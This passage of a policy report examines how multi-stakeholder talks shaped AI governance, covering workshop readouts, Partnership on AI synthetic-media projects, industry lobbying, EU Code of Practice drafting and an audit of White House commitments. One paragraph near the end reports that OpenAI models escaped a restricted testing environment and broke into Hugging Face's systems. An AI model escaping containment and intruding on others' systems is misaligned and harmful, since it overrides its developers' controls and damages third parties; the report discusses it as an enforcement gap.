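Organisers mostly invite people they know or know of. Gekker and colleagues recruited through professional networks and say that this may have biased their sample. Recruiting this way also makes different workshops less independent of one another than they look. At least four people on the San Francisco list, including the Berkeley professor Dawn Song, also contributed to the Singapore Consensus five months later. When two meetings reach the same conclusion, some of the agreement may come from people who took part in both.

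The Chatham House Rule does not protect trade secrets, because rivals in the room still hear what is said. At the dialogue in July, participants complained that they could learn little about how leading labs manage risks beyond what the labs publish. They suggested separating information that companies should make public from information they should share only with evaluators and public institutions. Officials could then receive sensitive test results in a session without competitors.

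Secrecy also affected the RAND and Irregular calculation. The researchers could count only the projects they knew about, and they admit that they may have missed confidential work. Under their formula, a single hidden company project halves the cost-effectiveness of an idea that nobody appears to be working on.

Startups find it harder to attend than large companies do because they have few staff to spare. Gekker and colleagues did not pay their participants, and Fathom's second meeting lasted three days at a resort. Foreign participants may also need visas, and the civil society coalitions asked the UN for more visa help. Finlay proposes a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society pay to take part, but does not mention startups.

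Organisers could do part of this work for much less money by collecting startups' ratings and objections on video calls beforehand. The experts who estimated effort for RAND and Irregular each spent about an hour on such a call. Organisers could then spend the travel budget on the founders whose answers differ most from everyone else's.

### What readouts leave out

Organisers usually review a readout before anyone else sees it, and they have reasons to emphasise agreement. Agreement makes the event look successful, and guests who recognise their own views in the text are more likely to come back. Readouts tend to reduce disagreements to phrases such as "some participants". The Brookings summary of the July dialogue is better than most. For example, it describes both sides of a disagreement over whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of human-level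 AI.

The reported consensus also tends to resemble what the convener already believed. Participants at a meeting hosted by supporters of open AI found that openness helps safety, and those at one hosted by human rights groups wanted governance based on human rights law. This need not be dishonest, because the organisers chose the subject and many of the guests share their interest in it. In one exception, the project on national deterrence strategies came first even though Irregular does not sell such strategies.

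Fathom says in its 2025 readout that many of the most valuable insights will have come from dinners and corridor conversations, which the readout does not cover. If so, even a complete transcript of the formal sessions would miss much of what participants learned.

Organisers could fix some of this with little effort by publishing the number of participants from each sector, as the Geneva organisers did, and taking a private vote before and after each discussion. Publishing those votes by sector would be most useful, but could reveal how individuals voted if a sector had only three or four participants. Organisers who asked the same questions at a series of workshops could combine the votes until each sector's group was large enough to report safely.

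## What participants say in interviews about the effect of taking part

Interviewers can ask participants about conversations over dinner and what happened after a meeting, which readouts rarely cover. For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed people who had worked on two projects at the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that Finlay runs. Large technology companies founded it in 2016 and help fund it through donations, but most of its partner organisations are civil society groups, which pay no dues.

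### Two projects on synthetic media

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or significantly altered. The first project advised on Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to write software that detects such media, and led to recommendations in 2020. The second produced the Synthetic Media Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build AI media tools, create content with them or distribute it. The framework covers disclosing the use of AI, getting consent from the people depicted, and telling responsible uses from harmful ones. The Partnership on AI says in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that the framework came out of four years of work and more than 100 viewpoints. When the Partnership published it in February 2023, it asked supporters for a case report every year but said it would not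 audit them (Partnership on AI, 2023).

Eighteen institutions formally joined at least one of the projects, including OpenAI, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS. None was a government department or agency, so neither project was strictly a mixed workshop. The work also lasted years, which gave people far more time to get to know one another than a workshop does.

Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from these institutions for an hour each: seven from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. She also interviewed ten policymakers, six in North America and four in Europe, who had worked on synthetic media but not on these projects. She expected some of the policymakers to be more critical of such efforts.

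### What participants thought they gained

Several participants came away expecting less of the tools for identifying synthetic media. An industry participant was surprised by how little watermarks, signals that toolmakers embed in a file, help to identify it. A civil society participant was surprised by how unreliable detection software was and how little it had improved since the competition. A media participant concluded that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors". These specific lessons are inconvenient for companies that promote technical fixes, but would be useful to an official drafting a law on AI labels.

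Participants also came to describe the problem in similar terms. They agreed that people treat pictures as records of reality, and that the main danger is misrepresentation, which can happen with or without AI. They disagreed about how harmful synthetic media is. Ten of the 23 interviewees thought it did more harm than good, five thought the opposite, and eight would not choose. (The paper gives the second figure as four, but its breakdown by sector adds up to five.) Sector did not predict these views well, since the seven industry participants split two, two and three.

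Many interviewees talked about trust. A media executive said that with enough trust, "you can focus on solving problems, not taking corporate positions". A civil society participant thought trust came from conversations that are "early and ongoing" and let people stretch their institution's view. Everyone agreed that governance generally goes better when the parties trust one another, but they could believe this without having seen trust change any decision in these projects.

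The third benefit participants described was material for later laws. One industry participant called voluntary guidelines "an important first step" towards agreement and said legislators should use the lessons from them. Policymakers who had not taken part in the projects also said well-timed guidance from several sectors informs their work. Leibowicz does not identify a law whose wording changed as a result.

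Some interviewees were blunt about the limits of voluntary commitments. An industry participant who had worked on them called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind", least of all joint action by several companies, but useful for understanding the motives of those who sign. The same participant was surprised by how hard it was to get companies to agree on even a minimum. A policymaker called voluntary commitments "all bogus" and joked that companies send NIST Valentine's cards because nobody enforces its guidelines. The industry participant's criticism counts for more, because a policymaker might be expected to prefer binding law, while this participant worked inside a company and was speaking to the person who had led both projects.

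### What the case reports say companies changed

Leibowicz's interviewees say little about specific decisions, so the best place to look for changes in practice is the framework's case reports, which supporters wrote themselves. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) analyses the first eleven, and the Partnership on AI (2024) released five more that November, from organisations including Meta and Microsoft.

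TikTok reported the clearest product change. It began asking users to disclose AI-generated content and gave them a switch for doing so when they post. According to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the framework gave TikTok examples of harmful use, and TikTok responded to its advice on disclosure. TikTok links the change to the framework, but it is unclear from the summary whether the company would have added the switch anyway.

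TikTok had other reasons to act. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok would automatically label material from other platforms that use Content Credentials, a separate technical standard for recording where a file came from. OpenAI, Microsoft and the voice-cloning startup Respeecher had adopted the same standard, and all three took part in the Partnership's projects. Because the standard and the projects involved many of the same companies at the same time, it is hard to tell which led TikTok to act.

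OpenAI's report is about a tool that recognises images made by its image generator, DALL·E. Partnership on AI's web summary says the framework gave OpenAI guidance on disclosure. OpenAI's own text, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (Partnership on AI, 2024), gives the framework a smaller role. OpenAI found the practices "broadly instructive" but wrote that they did not cover trade-offs, such as whether to put accuracy ahead of openness, or who should have access to the tool, which were the hard decisions. OpenAI also cited its July 2023 commitments to the White House and a wish to match or exceed its industry partners' promises.

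The gap is wider for CBC News, the Canadian public broadcaster. Its producers wanted to disguise a victim of romance fraud as an AI-generated person, and its standards office refused. In its web summary, the Partnership on AI says the framework gave CBC guidance to support its journalistic standards. But in the Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024), CBC wrote that the principles it applied were "entirely contained" in those standards, which were stricter than the framework. The refusal was "quick and easy". CBC would almost certainly have made the same decision without the framework.

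The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous and told viewers so in the narration and captions. Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* credits the framework for this disclosure. This is a believable example of a small change, but a broadcaster with its own editorial rules might well have told viewers anyway.

The reports also show what companies want from one another. TikTok and the dating app Bumble both wrote that synthetic images would be easier to identify if toolmakers attached information about a file's origin. OpenAI has since done so for DALL·E. This is consistent with talks helping companies coordinate, but neither company's report shows that its request influenced OpenAI.

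Leibowicz and Cardona accept that companies often promote voluntary rules to keep regulation away, and say that compulsory case reports were a way to add some accountability. Companies could still choose which case to describe and in how much detail. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), Leibowicz and Cardona later advised organisations to publish regular compliance reports and to consider outside verification where the stakes are high. Either would be better evidence than a company's report on a case it chose itself.

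### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the organisation. It supported dialogue, but had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly.

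The letter's second reason was that Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and the Partnership's members disagreed too much for it ever to support one. Some members sold the technology while others campaigned against it. A group whose main aim is a ban can reasonably decide that its time is better spent on governments, even if the talks are useful to people with more modest aims.

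Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020) that changing industry practice takes a lot of time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies were already making some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, citing Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake competition. But taking part in a competition is an activity rather than a change in practice, and Facebook was running this one. Lyons also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check her claim.

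According to the same article, Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales of facial recognition to American police that June, during mass protests. The suspensions were closer to what Access Now wanted than anything the Partnership had produced. The timing suggests that public pressure did more than the talks. But Access Now left more than two years before the framework came out, so its resignation doesn't show whether the framework worked.

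### How companies can use a workshop

Talks can also change what governments do, to companies' advantage. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, about how industry influences American AI policy. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including a few in Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

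The study distinguishes 15 channels of influence, of which agenda-setting is the most common. One British interviewee gave workshops as an example of agenda-setting, saying that companies host them to shape which harms from AI policymakers think matter. The table applies the definition of each channel to a mixed workshop, mostly with hypothetical examples.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it | How a workshop could serve it |
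|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | The host company's list of risks becomes the programme |
| Advocacy | 13 | Company staff make their case to officials in sessions and at dinner |
| Academic capture | 10 | A professor whose laboratory a company funds attends as an independent voice |
| Information management | 9 | A company presents its successful tests and leaves out the failures |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to a famous founder on questions outside the founder's expertise |
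| Media capture | 7 | A company co-hosts the event with a news outlet that then reports on it |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An official receives free travel or a prestigious speaking slot |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | A participant keeps reopening settled points until time runs out |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send more background material than officials can read |
| Revolving door | 6 or fewer | A company recruits an official it met there |
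| Relationship networks | 6 or fewer | Officials later call the people they know, who mostly work for companies |
| Group identity | 6 or fewer | Officials and local companies come to see foreign rivals as the common problem |
| Private regulator capture | 6 or fewer | Auditors get to know the companies they will later assess |
| Public relations | 6 or fewer | A company advertises its attendance as proof of responsibility |
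| Private threats | 6 or fewer | A company hints that it will sue if a rule goes ahead |

Other records support some of these concerns. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, but are weak evidence of how often companies use it or whether it works. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were much more alarmed, and described AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*.

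The two interview studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Leibowicz's participants wanted conversations to start early, before positions harden. A European interviewee in the other study thought the period before anyone drafts a law may matter most, because it determines what the law looks like, and worried that the most powerful companies could be more involved then. Like early conversations, trust has both a benefit and a risk. It lets an engineer admit that watermarks don't work well, but it also makes an official more likely to adopt the engineer's view of what the law should say.

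A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where officials feel they are losing even when the real question is political. The Partnership's projects are partly a counterexample, because the technical lessons people remembered were about what the technology could not do. Civil society and media participants may have helped with that. Wei and colleagues recommend giving people outside industry more access at the earliest stage. A mixed workshop can do this if someone other than a company sets the programme.

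### How far to trust the interviews

Leibowicz's sample leaves out the people most likely to be disappointed. She recruited from institutions that had formally joined the projects, so she would not have reached groups that had left, such as Access Now. She gave priority to people who had worked on both projects. Several people declined because of restrictions from their employers, which may have had more to hide or just stricter legal departments.

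She has also worked at the Partnership since it began, which she discloses at length. She did the research in her own time as a doctoral student at Oxford, without editorial oversight from her employer, and argues that people were more open with her because she knew the field. The harsh remarks about voluntary commitments support this. But people tend to overrate the effect of work they have put years into, and an interviewer who has spent as long on the same work will have trouble noticing when they do.

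The interview questions, printed at the end of the paper, are a more basic limitation. Leibowicz asked participants what insights they had gained and what barriers remained, but prepared no question about whether their organisations had done anything differently. Only the policymakers, who had not taken part in the projects, were asked directly about influence, in a question on how views from other sectors had informed their work.

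Wei and colleagues' study leans the other way, toward finding harm, because it looked only for harmful influence and left out cases where companies' involvement benefits the public. The interviewer also showed people a list of influence channels and asked which mattered most, which helps them remember but also suggests answers. The researchers contacted nobody then working for the main developers, so no insider could confirm or dispute what the interviewees suspected.

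An outside researcher could improve on both studies by starting from one decision, such as TikTok's disclosure switch, and interviewing the product managers who made it, including some who never attended a meeting. The researcher could ask when they first proposed the switch, who objected and what changed their minds, then check the answers against dated internal documents. If TikTok had scheduled the switch before joining the talks, the framework did not cause it.

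## How a mixed drafting process shaped the EU's code for general-purpose AI

Readouts and interviews rarely show whether talks changed the wording of a rule. Changes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are easier to trace because the European Commission published three drafts before the final text, and campaigners have seen some of the papers in which companies asked for changes.

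### Legal duties and a voluntary code

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Under Article 53 of the Act, providers must give the authorities technical documentation, give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of these requirements. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Regulators can identify these models by measures such as how much computation went into training them. Their providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attack.

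These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act describes them only in general terms. The Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain in more detail how to meet them. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. A company can decline to sign the Code, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must then show by other means that it complies with the Act.

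*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies signing the Code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Code still has less legal force than an officially recognised technical standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable with updates to October 2026, explains that the law presumes a company complies if it follows such a standard. Signing the Code does not create this presumption. The Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

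The Act also discouraged delay. If nobody had finished a code by 2 August 2025, the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, could have written the rules itself.

### Who talked to whom

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the first online meeting on 30 September. They included model providers, firms that build on their models, civil society, copyright holders and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The participants split into four working groups, while representatives of national governments followed the process through a separate board. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and these experts wrote the drafts and decided what to do with the comments.

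CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, puts industry at roughly 20 percent of participants. It describes several factions within both civil society and industry. Civil society included groups worried about catastrophic risks, groups concerned with privacy and other rights, and copyright holders' organisations. Industry included large developers, smaller model builders, firms using other companies' models, and open-source developers.

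The working groups allowed much less discussion than a workshop would. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes how participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Audience members could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat function, and they had to apply for speaking slots before they had seen the document under discussion. To find allies, an official of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards.

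Model providers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as European firms such as Mistral. It did not include civil society, so these workshops were not mixed either. The process as a whole brought the sectors together, but most of the detailed discussion took place in two separate channels, which the chairs had to connect.

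The schedule slightly favoured the providers. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and written comments closed on 15 January, so much of the comment period fell over Christmas. The provider workshops took place in the week of 20 January, so companies could discuss the draft with the chairs after written comments had closed, although all participants could attend a summary meeting on 27 January.

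### Three provisions, draft by draft

The second draft contained several concessions to industry. For example, it specified that a company reporting an incident was not admitting wrongdoing. Companies had worried about liability, but participants in the Singapore workshop earlier that month had also warned against discouraging incident reports, so the change may not have been a response to companies. Other changes made the draft stricter, so it clearly did not just follow industry requests. Providers would have to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year, and tell the authorities much more about their training data.

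The table follows three disputed provisions.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External assessment of models with systemic risk | Before release, only in limited cases | Compulsory, according to industry critics | Compulsory for new models, unless they are "similarly safe" to models that already comply |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies had to assess | Optional in most cases | Not listed by name, though fundamental rights are a potential systemic risk |
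| Copyright in datasets from other parties | Companies had to carry out "due diligence" | Companies had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information | Protections apply only to data from web crawling |

Several industry representatives had argued that compulsory external assessment would be too burdensome, unfeasible and beyond the scope of the Act. The second draft then limited it to leftover cases and stated that external assessment before release did not amount to "de facto preapproval", which providers had feared. The drafters answered this objection in the text itself, which is good evidence that the industry's request led to the change. Groups worried about catastrophic risks still wanted compulsory assessment. Companies did not all oppose it either, since CSIS reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted it too.

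Industry's gain did not last. After the third draft, the Disruptive Competition Project, which belongs to a trade association for technology companies, complained in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* of "mandatory external assessments" that legislators had already rejected when they negotiated the Act. The final Code nevertheless requires outside assessment of new models with systemic risk, except those that are "similarly safe", and free access for evaluators to the most capable versions. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) suggest that assessment may become the norm despite this exemption, since companies want each new release to differ from the last.

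This is the best evidence that large companies could not get whatever they wanted. It is less clear whose influence prevailed, because campaigners had asked for compulsory assessment but the chairs may have favoured it all along.

Corporate influence is more plausible in the list of systemic risks. The first draft named six such risks. The second divided risks into those that companies had to assess, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft used identical wording in confidential papers for national governments to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination be moved to the weaker category. The third draft made this change, so companies would have had to check for such discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

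Torchio and Goodger suggest that assessing the risk of discrimination had already become optional in the second draft, but in that case the two companies would have had no reason to ask for the change. The order of events makes it likely that the lobbying contributed to the change but doesn't prove it, because we can't tell from the papers whether the chairs saw them or who else had made the same request. The identical wording could mean that the companies coordinated directly, as Corporate Europe Observatory concludes, or that both copied a trade association's text. The American government also pressed the Commission to weaken the Code, but its letter became public in late April, more than a month after the third draft.

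Eight current and former members of the European Parliament then complained to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, and civil society groups sent her an open letter. Civil society also got its only dedicated workshop in this period, where participants heard that only minor changes were still possible. The drafters later dropped the two categories. This was more than a minor change, so outside pressure may have done more than the workshop to bring it about. But signatories must still analyse whether other risks, such as those to mental health, are systemic, which leaves companies to make many of the judgements that campaigners did not want to leave to them.

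Copyright aroused the strongest feelings. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft argued that the measures in the earlier drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making companies prove that they had complied. The third draft replaced "due diligence" on other parties' datasets with reasonable efforts to obtain information. It also replaced a ban on infringing uses with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. These changes match what the companies wanted, but the evidence again shows only that the changes followed the companies' requests, not that the requests caused them. Torchio and Goodger point out that the final measures leave out data that companies collect from connected devices or from users of their own platforms.

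Some of the most important late changes are hard to trace. The Disruptive Competition Project had objected to requirements covering the development of models, many of which never reach the market. The final Code requires companies to give regulators a full report on a model's risks only when they release it. The drafters also removed protections for whistleblowers, and no public document shows who asked for that. Participants submitted their last comments at the end of March, and the chairs then worked in private until July.

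### Did large companies have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". They pointed to the separate workshops and to short deadlines that were hard to meet for organisations with one or two people working on the subject. They also said the AI Office had broken a promise to circulate minutes of the provider meetings. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources are anonymous. The lobby papers and the published drafts are stronger evidence than the interviews.

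The investigators also found that the consultants supporting the AI Office had ties to the industry. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the Centre for European Policy Studies counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. The consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. Still, a summary can easily omit an inconvenient comment, and publishing the original comments would remove most of the suspicion.

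In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the more serious charge, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigns for strong enforcement. Their article gives no evidence for the claim of exclusive access, but Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups also saw the Commission become much less open around the time of the third draft.

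The Commission denied favouring anyone. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the provider workshops, which companies could attend in addition to the general meetings. The Commission's original justification was that providers have to apply the Code, so the chairs needed to know which measures would work. This is a better argument for meeting providers, but it doesn't explain why civil society had to wait until after the third draft for a workshop of its own.

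The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on other companies' models. The chairs also stressed that clear commitments had to leave room for the technology to change. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that took part, saw the whole drafting process as a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

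Companies had the opposite complaint. At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google said that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. CSIS similarly warned that a code written against industry would have no legitimacy. Developers were outnumbered, as Google said, but participants did not vote. When a few experts write the text, an hour of conversation with them probably gives a group more influence than a hundred extra seats in an online audience.

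The industry's legal argument matters because if the Code demands more than the Act, companies that sign are worse off than those that don't, and fewer will sign. CSIS wanted the Code to succeed but agreed with the industry on some points. It criticised a measure in the second draft that required providers to ensure that firms using their models evaluated them just as rigorously, because this created a new duty for those firms. In other cases, it is hard to tell whether a measure goes beyond the Act, because the Act gives so little detail on how to evaluate a model.

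The Commission wanted large developers to sign the Code, which gave them another advantage. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the big companies the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". Campaigners could make no equivalent threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while other groups stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them.

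Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had more leverage than it was using, since it could adopt the Code without the companies' agreement and use it to judge their compliance. The deadline seems to have helped, as the final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties took effect.

### Who signed, and how startups fared

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Google warned at the same time that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Meta refused to sign, and Apple, which was reportedly invited to the provider workshops, is not among the signatories either.

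Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risks and includes external assessments. In a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The company must therefore find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice is useful evidence about what companies found hard to accept.

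The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April. Eight mostly little-known names had disappeared and one had appeared, without explanation. All the large developers remained. Some of the eight may not have been providers of general-purpose models, so the fall is not good evidence that support for the Code is weakening.

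Many of the remaining signatories are fairly small, such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs. The most demanding chapter applies to them only if they build models with systemic risk. But during the drafting, the "startups" with direct access to the chairs included OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already worth billions. Startups that built on other firms' models had to make their case in the working groups.

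Some measures in the second draft would have suited only large companies. One was a suggestion that signatories consider assigning extra engineers to research teams without adding to their safety researchers' workload. CSIS thought that, at best, only large firms could manage this. There was also a dispute over who should assess risks once a startup has built a product on a model. Civil society groups protested against leaving this entirely to the firms that build on models, and said the large technology companies had long wanted that arrangement.

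Many startups would presumably have agreed with the campaigners, since the startups would have had to do the work without full knowledge of the model. This was an unusual chance for business and civil society to form an alliance, but the two groups were unlikely to discover it in online meetings where they could barely speak. A small workshop with startups, campaigners and model providers, held before the second draft, could have tested who was able to carry out each assessment.

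Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Less is known about what they have changed. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such a document is useful to regulators but is not evidence of a change in practice.

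Even the meaning of some commitments remained uncertain, which shows that an agreed text can leave many hard decisions to whoever interprets it later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than fifteen months after the final text, interprets a commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Companies must assign four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The study includes a checklist because companies most needed clarification on this point.

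### The law in late 2026

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act. The main change was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in recruitment or medical devices. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside regulated products. The timetable for the duties for general-purpose models did not change.

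The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up enforcement bodies. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the first one appeared in October 2026. The Code took just over nine months from the first meeting to the final text. This speed favours the Code's method, but the comparison is not quite fair. Standards committees need consensus, whereas the chairs of the Code could overrule anyone. Standards also have greater legal effect and have to cover many kinds of product.

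The amendments let all small and medium-sized companies, including startups, use a simplified way of meeting the quality management requirement for high-risk systems that only the very smallest could use before. They also extend several existing concessions to somewhat larger companies, so that a growing firm does not lose them all at once. The duty to make staff knowledgeable about AI became a duty to take measures that support their learning. According to the regulation, consultations had shown that the stricter version did not suit every company and was an extra burden for smaller ones in particular. The public record on the Code rarely includes this kind of explanation for a change.

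The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information.

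The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened a channel for firms that build on models to report problems with providers, and a tool for whistleblowers. The tool gives employees somewhere to report a problem, which replaces part of what the drafters removed from the Code, but it doesn't restore the commitments that companies would have made to protect those employees.

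The Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in its evaluation unit. In 2025, Torchio and Goodger had already called for more recruitment, noting that Britain's AI Security Institute had 250 employees.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Code had left this gap open. Ten months before the breach, Torchio and Goodger had warned that regulators might discover dangerous new capabilities too late, and had proposed that companies share interim reports before release. The drafters could not have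 closed the gap in the Act, but they could have kept more commitments about development, which signatories would then have had to follow during testing.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes a November open letter in which The Future Society, Pour Demain and others ask the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines. These groups argue that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

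## Whether companies changed their conduct after meetings with governments

Outsiders can check whether companies keep the promises they make publicly to governments. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024.

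The companies made eight promises. They would test their own models for weaknesses, share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard model weights against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change. No law required these steps, and the White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies took them.

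### An audit of the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal model weights. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as "protecting children", which companies and their critics are also unlikely to interpret the same way.

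The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

Companies did best on their promise to label AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks, which inflated that average. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other promise.

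The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 percent, but its results section gives 23 because Palantir's score is 0 in one part and 100 in the other. Both averages are low, though companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, so some may be better protected than their scores suggest. They don't have the same reason to hide rewards for people who report flaws, where the average was 34 percent, because a reward only works if people know about it.

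Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers.

The audit measures whether companies did what they promised, not whether the promise changed their conduct. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. Their automated searches also covered company actions since the start of 2023, so they could include work that predated the promise. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business already fitted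 the commitments better.

The Frontier Model Forum, the association of large developers, may be one effect. The companies had promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices, and four of them founded the Forum in the same month, though they may have planned it before they made the promise. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the audit.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

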